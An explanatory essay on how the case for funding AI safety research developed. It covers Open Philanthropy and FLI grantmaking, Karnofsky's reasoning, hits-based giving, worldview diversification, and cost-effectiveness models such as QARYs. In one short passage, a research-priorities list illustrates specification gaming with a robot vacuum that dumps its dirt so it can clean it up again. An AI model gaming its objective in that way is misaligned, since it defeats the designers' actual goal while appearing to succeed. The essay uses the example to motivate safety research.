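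FLI offered about $6 million of Musk's gift in its first research grant competition. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the total. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that 37 teams were to share about $7 million.

According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy followed the competition closely and added money because it concluded that FLI would otherwise have to reject promising proposals. It thought some of the researchers would probably have found money elsewhere, but it also wanted to avoid discouraging good academics from entering a new field. FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly over three years, at $2 million a year, so every one-year project would have left some of the later money unused. Open Philanthropy's grant made it easier to fund short projects.

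### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky explained his change of view in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had met supporters of the Singularity Institute in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, and had accepted from the start that powerful AI was possible and might not share human values. His main objection to the Institute was that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it. He assumed that experts had strong counterarguments and had not bothered to publish them. In 2012 he guessed that these counterarguments involved his distinction between tools and agents.

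He had also believed for some time that he disagreed with most of the Institute's supporters mainly about Pascal's mugging, even though the Institute itself rejected such arguments. The table shows how his views changed.

| Earlier belief | Belief in 2016 | What changed it, by his account |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have strong arguments against worrying | No academic field has the relevant expertise, and few researchers have thought about the problem | Meeting AI researchers after moving to San Francisco in 2013, the reception of *Superintelligence*, and Puerto Rico |
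| Supporters rely on infinitesimal chances | Key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute argue for chances of at least 1% or 10% | Conversations, including the one with Yudkowsky in January 2014 |
| Tools are easier to build than agents, and people can see how they work | Agents may be easier to build, and their workings hard to understand | Progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) |
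| Projects seldom succeed without frequent feedback | Some speculative, long-term projects do | The history of philanthropy and science |

Karnofsky described *Superintelligence* as the most dramatic influence. He had skimmed it before publication, thought it made much the same case as MIRI, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Russell agreed that giving AI the right goals was a problem. None of the critics used Karnofsky's argument about tools, so it could hardly explain why experts had stayed silent.

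He wrote this account after making the decision it explains, but some of it can be checked against earlier documents. In a June 2014 note, before *Superintelligence* was published, he already suspected that AI risk was neglected and thought the stakes might justify acting on a small chance. The book and the conference seem to have removed an objection rather than given him a new reason to care.

In spring 2016, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* rated the cause's importance extremely high, its neglectedness high and its tractability reasonable. He defined "transformative" AI as AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more, and was much surer that the chance was at least 1%. He used an expected-value framework and judged that the stakes more than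 made up for a 90% chance that the work would not matter within 20 years. That requires the work to be more than ten times as valuable as the alternatives if transformative AI does arrive. He thought it was, at least compared with Open Philanthropy's work on American policy, but gave no figure.

His team had asked to speak with 35 AI researchers and had spoken with 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptics declined. Most of the others were generally supportive but had spent little time on the question.

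Karnofsky meant the priority to apply more to senior staff time than to money, because few projects were ready to fund. The grants soon grew anyway. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2016 grant of $5.5 million to Russell's new centre at Berkeley, then Open Philanthropy's largest in the field.

### Funding without a single ranking

Karnofsky had spent years telling donors to distrust large, speculative claims, so he had to explain why he was now acting on one. In 2016 Open Philanthropy described an approach it called hits-based giving, in which a few great successes make up for many failures. It was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is worth the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, because both cost $2,000 per expected death prevented.

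Its historical examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crops, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky acknowledged that such a list might suffer from survivorship bias, since people forget the failures.

The numerical example avoids the difficulty he had raised with Beckstead in 2010 because it gives the odds, which nobody could do for AI. Instead of calculating, Open Philanthropy considered the best and worst plausible results, assessed the three criteria, and relied on staff who knew the field well or trusted someone who did. It still aimed for high expected value, but it estimated this mostly by judgement, whereas Salamon had tried to calculate it by multiplication. This makes its conclusions harder to check than hers. Coefficient Giving still describes its approach in these terms.

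A funder that accepts long odds still has to decide how much to spend on each cause. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defines a "worldview" as a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. He compares bed nets, at about $100 per year of life saved, with campaigns to free hens from cages, which he estimated gained the equivalent of a year of a hen's life for a cent. By these figures, the campaigns are 10,000 times as good as bed nets if hens' lives matter as much as people's, and worthless if hens do not matter. Few people's values would make the two about equal. The same is true of AI risk and global health, where the comparison depends on how much future people count and how far to trust rough estimates.

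Karnofsky proposed putting substantial money behind each worldview he found plausible, partly because of diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes such as AI risk, once a funder was giving tens of millions of dollars a year, giving ten times as much would achieve only twice as much. Suppose a funder can bring ten causes to that level, where one does 5 units of good and the other nine do 1 each. Dividing the money equally achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units, while putting it all into the best cause achieves 10.

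It becomes better to concentrate the money once the best cause is more than nine times as good as the others. Salamon's estimate made AI 8,000 times as good as the best health charity, and counting Bostrom's future populations would make the gap much larger. The argument from diminishing returns therefore works only for someone who has already discounted such figures heavily. Karnofsky had done so through something like cluster thinking, and he considered the worldviews to be "in the same ballpark".

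His other main argument does not depend on the causes being comparable. He imagined that people with different values, before any of them knew who would be rich, might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would spend some of it on the others' causes. If ten times the money achieves only twice the good, the rich person gives up at most half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and the others gain a great deal.

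He also hoped that a funder with ten very different causes would have at least one visible success. If each had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 65%. Having no successes would therefore be weak evidence of bad judgement, because it would happen about a third of the time even if the funder had assessed every cause correctly.

In 2018 Open Philanthropy said that if it measured all its grants in the same terms, it would probably put all its money behind one worldview, which it did not want to do. So it planned separate budgets for the long-term future, for people now, and for people and animals now. The early question of whether a dollar did more good in AI safety or in global health then mattered only for the size of each budget. *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas* criticizes this approach, arguing that Open Philanthropy should not have made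 its grants for criminal justice and land use reform because they did much less good in expectation than its grants for animals and catastrophic risks.

### Did the comparisons cause the funding?

The expected-value case for work on AI risk changed little between 2010 and 2016, but the funder's decision changed, so the case alone cannot explain the timing. The dates fit better with deep learning's rapid progress, the publication of *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the open letter that well-known scientists signed in 2015. Karnofsky mentioned all three among his reasons, but not Salamon's calculation or any other estimate of lives per dollar. His remarks on Pascal's mugging suggest that the most extreme claims for the importance of AI risk may have delayed the funding by making him doubt the people who made them.

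However, other foundations could read the same book and news. In 2016 Karnofsky knew of no other private funder as large as Musk who was focused on the risk. Open Philanthropy was unusual because it had set out to find important causes that others neglected, and its staff included people who took future generations seriously. In an August 2015 post on the GiveWell blog, Beckstead argued that even someone who considers humanity's long-run potential overwhelmingly important should work on catastrophes that would not kill everyone. He added that several colleagues broadly shared his views.

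Biosecurity ranked above AI in both 2014 and 2015, although it had no equivalent of *Superintelligence* or Musk's gift. This suggests that the team's criteria had already led it to catastrophic risks, and that the events of 2014 and 2015 moved AI up the list.

Musk's gift shows that funding for AI risk did not depend only on cost-effectiveness comparisons. Fortune (2015) grouped him with Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates as prominent people who feared what AI might do, and neither Fortune nor CSER mentions any comparison with other causes. He gave FLI over eight times as much as Open Philanthropy did in 2015, so the first large research programme would probably have gone ahead without the comparisons, though on a slightly smaller scale. By 2016, however, Musk was concentrating his time and much of his money on OpenAI, a new company that aimed to build advanced AI itself, and Open Philanthropy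 became the steady funder of outside research.

The rival explanations are also hard to separate from the influence of the early comparisons. Bostrom had made the expected-value case long before he wrote *Superintelligence*, and donors paid part of his institute's costs. Karnofsky thought that effective altruists deserved much of the credit for what attention AI risk had received. The early comparisons may have mattered most by keeping small organisations going until one of them produced a book that scientists and billionaires read. Nobody can say whether Bostrom would have written it anyway, since his institute had other funding too.

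Personal connections may also have led funders to take up AI risk. Beckstead was Karnofsky's housemate and had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Muehlhauser had moved from MIRI to GiveWell, and MIRI's next director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Five applicants for the 2015 grants had ties to the Future of Humanity Institute. So did Daniel Dewey, a friend of Beckstead's who helped run the competition. Dewey later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, as Open Philanthropy noted in its review of the grant.

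Karnofsky called his changing social circle a relatively minor factor, but people are poor judges of how much their friends influence them. He had, however, known many of these people since 2007 and had turned down their favourite charity for years, so knowing them had not been enough to persuade him. But he grew closer to them as his views changed, and the people who brought him the arguments were often the ones he was getting to know. In 2016, he listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

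On this evidence, the habit of comparing causes was probably necessary for Open Philanthropy's commitment, though not for Musk's. The numerical estimates mattered much less than the idea that a neglected problem with enormous stakes deserved a serious look.

### What scholars and critics say

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, traces the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and describes four channels that spread their ideas: online communities (including career advice), forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Cost-effectiveness estimates spread through the first channel, on LessWrong and through 80,000 Hours. The study supports the view that a community built the field deliberately, but it does not show how much of the money would have come without these channels.

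Other critics think the comparisons disguised a decision that effective altruism's leaders had already made. The title of Gleiberman (2023), *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, names the alleged tactic. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* draws on Gleiberman's dissertation, which distinguishes a "public-facing" movement concerned with poverty from a "core" concerned with AI. Techdirt cites old forum discussions in which members planned how to present themselves, and concludes that the movement "has always been devoted to this agenda" and used poverty to attract recruits and donations.

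Some of the record fits this, including the Singularity Institute's quiet work with other effective altruist groups and GiveWell's admitted reluctance to discuss the far future. But "always" is wrong for the organisation that provided most of the money. GiveWell had publicly turned the Institute down, and Open Philanthropy announced its interest in AI on its blog before making any grants in the area. A group hiding its real agenda would have had little reason to spend years arguing against it.

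In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group effective altruism and longtermism with transhumanism and several related movements, trace these to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that the same beliefs drive the race to build general-purpose AI. They are right that some people belonged to several of these movements, and that people who wanted to make AI safe often also wanted to build it. But shared origins cannot explain why GiveWell rejected the argument about AI risk in 2012 and accepted much of it by 2015.

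The scholarly chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* finds that donors focus more on technical questions than social ones, get little useful feedback because the dangers lie in the future, and face a tension when they try to promote safety through the companies building the most capable systems.

### The money now

Coefficient Giving expected to commit $1 billion or more to AI safety in 2026, about a fifth of what it has directed to all causes since 2014, which Causeartist's *Coefficient Giving* puts at over $5 billion. This has not necessarily taken money from global health, since Coefficient Giving has also lowered the bar for its health grants. It still divides its work among several worldviews, and its *Worldview diversification* includes one based on scientific and technological progress.

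Other donors are becoming more important. Manifund's totals for the whole field, minus Coefficient Giving's figures, leave about $220 million from other donors for 2025 and up to $850 million for 2026, although the two sources may not count grants in the same way. Much more could come from the AI companies. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, Fortune reported that the company's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The founders may choose other causes, but for every $10 billion their shares are worth, the pledges would provide $8 billion, over four times what all the main funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

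Donations on this scale would create a conflict of interest. A charity that tests Anthropic's models, or campaigns for laws that would slow the company down, could depend on donors whose wealth rises and falls with Anthropic's share price. It could become more cautious without being told to. Selling the shares early and giving the proceeds to independent grantmakers would reduce the problem, but the donors would keep their influence over the company. Fortune reported that the founders can give away the full 80% and keep their majority of the votes on almost everything.

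The connections are also long-standing. Amodei, one of the seven founders, advised Open Philanthropy on its 2015 report and helped assess applications for the FLI grants. Open Philanthropy had accepted some conflicts of this kind as part of hits-based giving. It argued that if a few projects do most of the good, refusing to fund friends could mean missing the best ones. It promised to tell the people making each decision about such connections and to seek the views of staff who had none. Outsiders could check some of these connections because the page on the FLI grant listed friendships and shared houses. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing information about its staff's personal relationships with the organisations it worked with.

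## Effects on which AI research was funded

Once donors decided to support work on AI risk, the same reasoning about marginal dollars, neglectedness and uncertain inputs affected which projects they thought worth funding. In 2009 it led the Singularity Institute to ask for money mainly to recruit and persuade people rather than to work out how to build safe AI.

### What $1,000 would have bought in 2009

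Salamon told the donor who was choosing between the Institute and SENS that more money would "more rapidly mobilize talented or powerful people", many of them outside the Institute. She wanted people with money, brains or influence to take the risk seriously, and better strategy for those who already did. Her examples of recent and planned work included:

- talks and papers, on subjects such as arms control and machine ethics, to win academic allies
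- the Singularity Summit, which roughly broke even if the president's time counted as a cost
- the summer fellows programme
- a web application for forecasting AI
- conference grants for people presenting work on AI risk
- planning for a popular book

One donor was already paying for a paper on decision theory, the project closest to the mathematics of safe AI, and existing donations covered Yudkowsky's research. A further donation would therefore have done little for the technical work that made the Institute distinctive.

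Spending on recruitment makes sense if recruits are cheap. Salamon reported that at least three of the summer fellows had gone on to do useful research. If none of them would have done it otherwise, the $30,000 programme gained researchers at $10,000 each. By comparison, the LessWrong post on safety culture put one year of a graduate student's time at $100,000. But recruiting only helps if the recruits find something useful to do, and Yudkowsky himself doubted that persuading researchers to care about safety would be enough.

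### Paying for forecasts

*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) describes a web application called The Uncertain Future. Users entered separate probabilities for questions such as how long computers would keep getting faster, how much computing power it would take to model a brain, and whether a nuclear war would interrupt progress. The program combined the answers into a forecast of when AI might arrive. Users who knew nothing about nuclear war could adopt the expert estimates shown beside the question.

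Rayhawk and colleagues wanted to stop people from relying on one vivid story about the future. If a story needs three independent things to happen, each with a 70% chance, the story has about a 34% chance of coming true. They thought forecasting was worthwhile as long as there was a non-negligible chance that human-level AI would arrive this century and matter as much as the industrial revolution. Karnofsky treated uncertain inputs as a reason to discount an estimate, but the Institute also saw them as a reason to fund research that might reduce the uncertainty.

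AI Impacts, a small research project, looked for new evidence, whereas the application could only combine what people already believed. It compared the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers and searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, according to the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The search for sudden jumps mattered to the early estimates because Salamon had said that gradual progress might cut the number of lives saved per dollar by a factor of ten. AI Impacts received $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute and $49,310 from FLI, which together paid for a part-time researcher until September 2016.

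Research like this can be worth its cost even if it improves a funder's decisions only slightly, though it is worth nothing if the funder ignores it. Suppose a funder has $7 million to spend on one of two kinds of safety work, and one is twice as good as the other, but the funder has no idea which. If a study raises the chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 55%, the expected benefit rises by about 3%, as much as it would if the funder had another $230,000 to spend. That sum is almost five times what FLI gave AI Impacts.

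FLI also funded a project by Seth Baum that was closer to Salamon's original calculation. Baum proposed to map the steps by which people might build superintelligent AI, estimate the probability of each, and calculate how much various actions would help. Donors still support forecasting. The AI Futures Project, which is funded by donations and grants, publishes its members' probabilities for when AI will fully automate software engineering. Many people use such forecasts to choose careers, though this does not show that the forecasts improve their choices.

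### Problems nobody else was studying

By 2015 MIRI was using neglectedness as an explicit test for its own research. *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (Soares, 2015) gives three conditions a problem must meet: people can't leave it to a future AI, researchers can make progress on it now, and few others are working on it. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that software meets its specification, didn't meet the last condition because it already had significant funding.

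To find suitable problems, MIRI (2015) asked what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. Its example was programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. Given unlimited computing power, researchers knew in principle how to write a program that gets the highest score on a test. The program would consider every possible explanation of how its actions affect the score, rule out those that don't fit its observations, and choose the actions expected to score highest under the rest. But the world provides no score for diamonds, so the program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and still recognise them after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write that program, even with unlimited computing power.

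Most AI researchers were trying to do in practice what they could already do in principle, so they neglected problems that they couldn't yet solve even in principle. They may have overlooked something valuable, or they may have had good reason to think the approach would fail. Open Philanthropy asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review some of MIRI's theoretical papers, and got the impression from the reviews that the work had little potential to reduce AI risk. In 2017 the head of Open Philanthropy's technical safety work put the chance that MIRI's theory would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. He put the chance that it would be very helpful at about 10%, after allowing for its lack of support among AI researchers and for more promising alternatives, such as training AI to reason from human examples and feedback.

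By Cotton-Barratt's formula, the next dollar does more good in an approach with a 10% chance of success than in one with a 50% chance if the second already has more than five times as much funding. So the low estimate was a reason to fund less of this research, but not necessarily to stop funding it.

A bigger problem with starting from theory was the time it could take. MIRI pointed out that Claude Shannon published a method for playing perfect chess, given unlimited computing power, in 1950, and that Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, came 46 years later. The example supports starting with theory if advanced AI is half a century away, but the theory may come too late if advanced AI is ten years away.

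### What the 2015 grants paid for

Karnofsky had wanted projects that real-world feedback could correct, and experts who endorsed them. Academic computer science could provide both. With its 2015 call for proposals, FLI published a list of research topics by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. The list starts with problems of the near future, including unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and legal liability for self-driving cars. It then divides technical safety into four parts:

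- verification: proving that a system meets its specification
- validity: making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly
- security: preventing outsiders from manipulating the system
- control: letting people correct the system once it is running

The list illustrates validity with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can do this by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt, so its designers should have specified a clean floor instead.

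The same four parts reappear in the discussion of AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks, so academics could study a problem in existing systems and argue that the results would matter later. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also avoided the dispute about future lives. They compared safety research with home insurance, which people buy even though their house will probably not burn down. The comparison makes a modest budget sound sensible, but an insurer can calculate the chance of a fire and has to pay if one happens, whereas nobody could say how likely the research was to prevent a disaster.

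The Future of Life Institute (2015) invited roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to submit full proposals and chose the winners from those. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University was to work on AI that explains its decisions, and Tom Dietterich on systems that act cautiously when they encounter something their designers did not anticipate. Owain Evans planned to teach AI what people value by observing their choices, while allowing for their procrastination and mistakes. MIRI won a grant for its theoretical work. Other projects covered the economic effects of AI, liability for the harm it causes, and human control of weapons.

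The programme also supported the kinds of work Salamon listed in 2009. By 2015 she was at the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and she won a grant to train AI researchers. The table shows some of the grants for strategy, forecasting and education.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Research centre on AI strategy and policy | $1,500,000 |
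| Wendell Wallach | Workshops on controlling autonomous machines | $180,000 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Setting priorities for AI safety | $119,670 |
| Anna Salamon | Rationality training for AI researchers | $111,757 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Summer programme in rationality | $88,050 |
| Moshe Vardi | Meeting on AI and the future of work | $69,000 |
| AI Impacts | Forecasting | $49,310 |

These seven grants add up to about $2.1 million, or 30% of what FLI planned to award.

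GiveWell was pleased with the range of projects, because it thought nobody could yet know which research would matter, but it noticed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented. FLI had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. GiveWell suspected that the small sums were part of the reason. Making many small grants is sensible when nobody knows which approach will work, but here it may have put off experts in deep learning, which soon came to dominate AI.

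After a year and a half, Open Philanthropy counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme. It thought 4 of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and it might have funded another 9 itself. It had also become more worried that some researchers described their existing work as AI safety to get a grant. A funder that rewards feedback and academic respectability makes this more likely, because established researchers already have projects with measurable results.

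### Dividing work between near and distant AI

Cotton-Barratt's grant funded work on applying cost-effectiveness reasoning within AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* describes the dilemma he planned to study. Advanced AI was probably many years away, which favoured building up theory and expertise. But people are better at answering questions about the near future, and only people working now could prepare for AI that arrived soon.

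Near-sightedness is partly a good reason to work on near-term problems, because such work is more likely to turn out useful. In his 2015 report on dividing work across time, Cotton-Barratt includes it in a comparison between AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") and AI that arrives in the 50 years after that ("later"):

value of work on soon ÷ value of work on later = (*p*ₛ/*p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ/*n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ/*r*ₛ)

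Here *p* is the probability of each scenario, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total work that people will have done on it by the time they need a solution. The last ratio is upside down because an extra hour counts for less when others do more. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and the medians give

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Work on early AI was about three times as valuable, although early AI was less than a quarter as likely. The individual estimates varied enormously. Taking the lowest answer to each question gives 0.12, and the highest gives 153.

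This model assumes that today's work does not attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt's alternative assumes that it does, and that the total keeps growing in proportion to what people have already done. The comparison then depends on past work instead of future work. The researchers' median guess was that people had done three times as much work on the later scenario, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so by this model work on distant AI is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. He tentatively favoured more work on early AI, partly because people avoid it for fear of looking silly if AI does not arrive soon and 20 years of preparation seem wasted.

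The grant was meant to replace these guesses with better estimates. For example, the project would measure near-sightedness by checking how well people in the past had predicted ways of dealing with coming problems. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* that by September 2016 Cotton-Barratt had presented ideas at a workshop and developed the models informally. He had decided that the models should also distinguish futures in which one group with advanced AI gains a decisive advantage from those in which nobody does. He had also helped draft the research agenda for Bostrom's new centre.

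*Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* (Cotton-Barratt, 2017), a set of slides from January of that year, compares preparing for AI in five years with preparing for AI in 50 years by multiplying the likelihood of each scenario by how much difference the work would make. If the 50-year scenario is ten times as likely, but work makes 20 times as much difference in the five-year scenario, people should prepare for AI in five years. In keeping with their "focus on framing, not answers", the slides don't estimate either ratio. The project had been meant to tell the AI safety community what to fund, but it had produced a better way to think about that choice.

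Expected arrival dates for AI have since moved much closer, as Coefficient Giving's forecast shows. If early AI is now as likely as later AI, and the other medians stay the same, work on early AI is 15 times as valuable as work on later AI in the first model and three times as valuable in the second. In the second model, work on early AI is more valuable as long as early AI is more than a third as likely as later AI.

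The other medians have probably changed too, because so much money has gone into safety research on current systems. If early AI will now receive as much work in total as later AI, the first model's result falls from 15 to 1.5. Shorter timelines are a strong reason to prefer work that can help within a few years, but they don't make every near-term project neglected.

### Counting research years

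In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, tried a narrower calculation. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness means making AI withstand inputs designed to fool it. A professor's year counts ten times as much as a research scientist's, and a graduate student's or engineer's counts a tenth as much. Work on a more relevant topic counts for more.

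The method resembles the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) in health economics. It avoids guessing how much research reduces the risk of extinction, so nobody can use the result to compare AI safety with bed nets. The table compares two programs with the cost of paying researchers directly: events at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and a prize for detecting hidden flaws called trojans.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
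|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan detection prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Funding a scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

By this estimate, a party was about 170 times as cost-effective as paying a scientist. The model assumes that each guest's research will shift very slightly towards safety for years afterwards, and that some guests are professors. Its rough guest count includes anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The party would still be more cost-effective if its effect were a hundredth of what the model assumes, but not if it were a thousandth. The Center for AI Safety called most of the model's inputs first-pass guesses and the analysis a starting point for discussion. Both this analysis and Salamon's list favour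 recruiting people over paying for research because a small influence on many careers adds up to a large estimated effect.

The Center's model also treats research as 20% less valuable for each year it comes later, mainly because early researchers can influence a small field more. At that rate, a year of research now is worth six years of research done eight years from now, which is roughly when a student halfway through university would finish a PhD. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, because researchers had better systems to study, a year of research now would be worth less than a quarter as much as a year of research then. This assumption can determine whether a funder should support students or working researchers. Shorter timelines favour working researchers, since a student may not finish training before the research is needed.

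### Policy, present harms and public pressure

Critics object that marginal reasoning led funders to neglect policy, public campaigns and the harm AI already does. There is evidence for much of this. QARYs do not count work by politicians or lobbyists. MIRI called AI a global coordination problem as well as a technical one, but left coordination to others. GiveWell listed counterproductive regulation among the risks of its 2015 grant, although it expected the grant to make such regulation less likely. Six of the 37 winning projects concerned policy or strategy, and Open Philanthropy doubted that it would have funded them itself.

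Technical work was easier to justify because its results were easier to track. According to an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Cotton-Barratt's colleague Max Dalton built a model of how money turns into progress, which worked best for technical projects for the same reason. Another colleague, Seb Farquhar, found that policy, strategy and outreach had not kept up with the growth of the field, and suggested new university courses to train people in these areas.

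The complaint that AI safety funding neglected present harms is only partly fair. The 2015 research priorities included jobs, privacy, weapons and whether automation would increase inequality along lines of race, class and gender. But funding a study of inequality does little for people who are losing their jobs, and the case for giving to AI safety always depended mainly on preventing far larger disasters.

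Defenders of marginal reasoning can reply that it does not exclude policy work or public campaigns. Farquhar used it to argue for more policy work, because funding for policy lagged. A public campaign may achieve nothing until it has enough supporters, but if nobody knows how many are enough, each new supporter has some chance of making the difference, just as each dollar does in Cotton-Barratt's model of hard research problems.

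A better reason for caution was that donors might push in the wrong direction. Cotton-Barratt advised people to target something only if they could change it, it mattered, and they knew which direction was good. He gave the amount of well-directed safety work as an example of a good target and the date when advanced AI arrives as an example of a bad one. That advice counted against campaigning for a slowdown. It depended on a judgement about what people could know and change in 2017, so it could become outdated even if the reasoning was sound.

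Opinion within the field has moved towards policy. At a recent summit on existential risk, 43 of 59 respondents wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Respondents also named advocacy and policy among the areas that most deserved extra investment. FLI, which once asked computer scientists for research proposals, now campaigns for regulation. In March 2026 it announced plans to work with Florida's state agencies to protect families from harmful AI companion apps.
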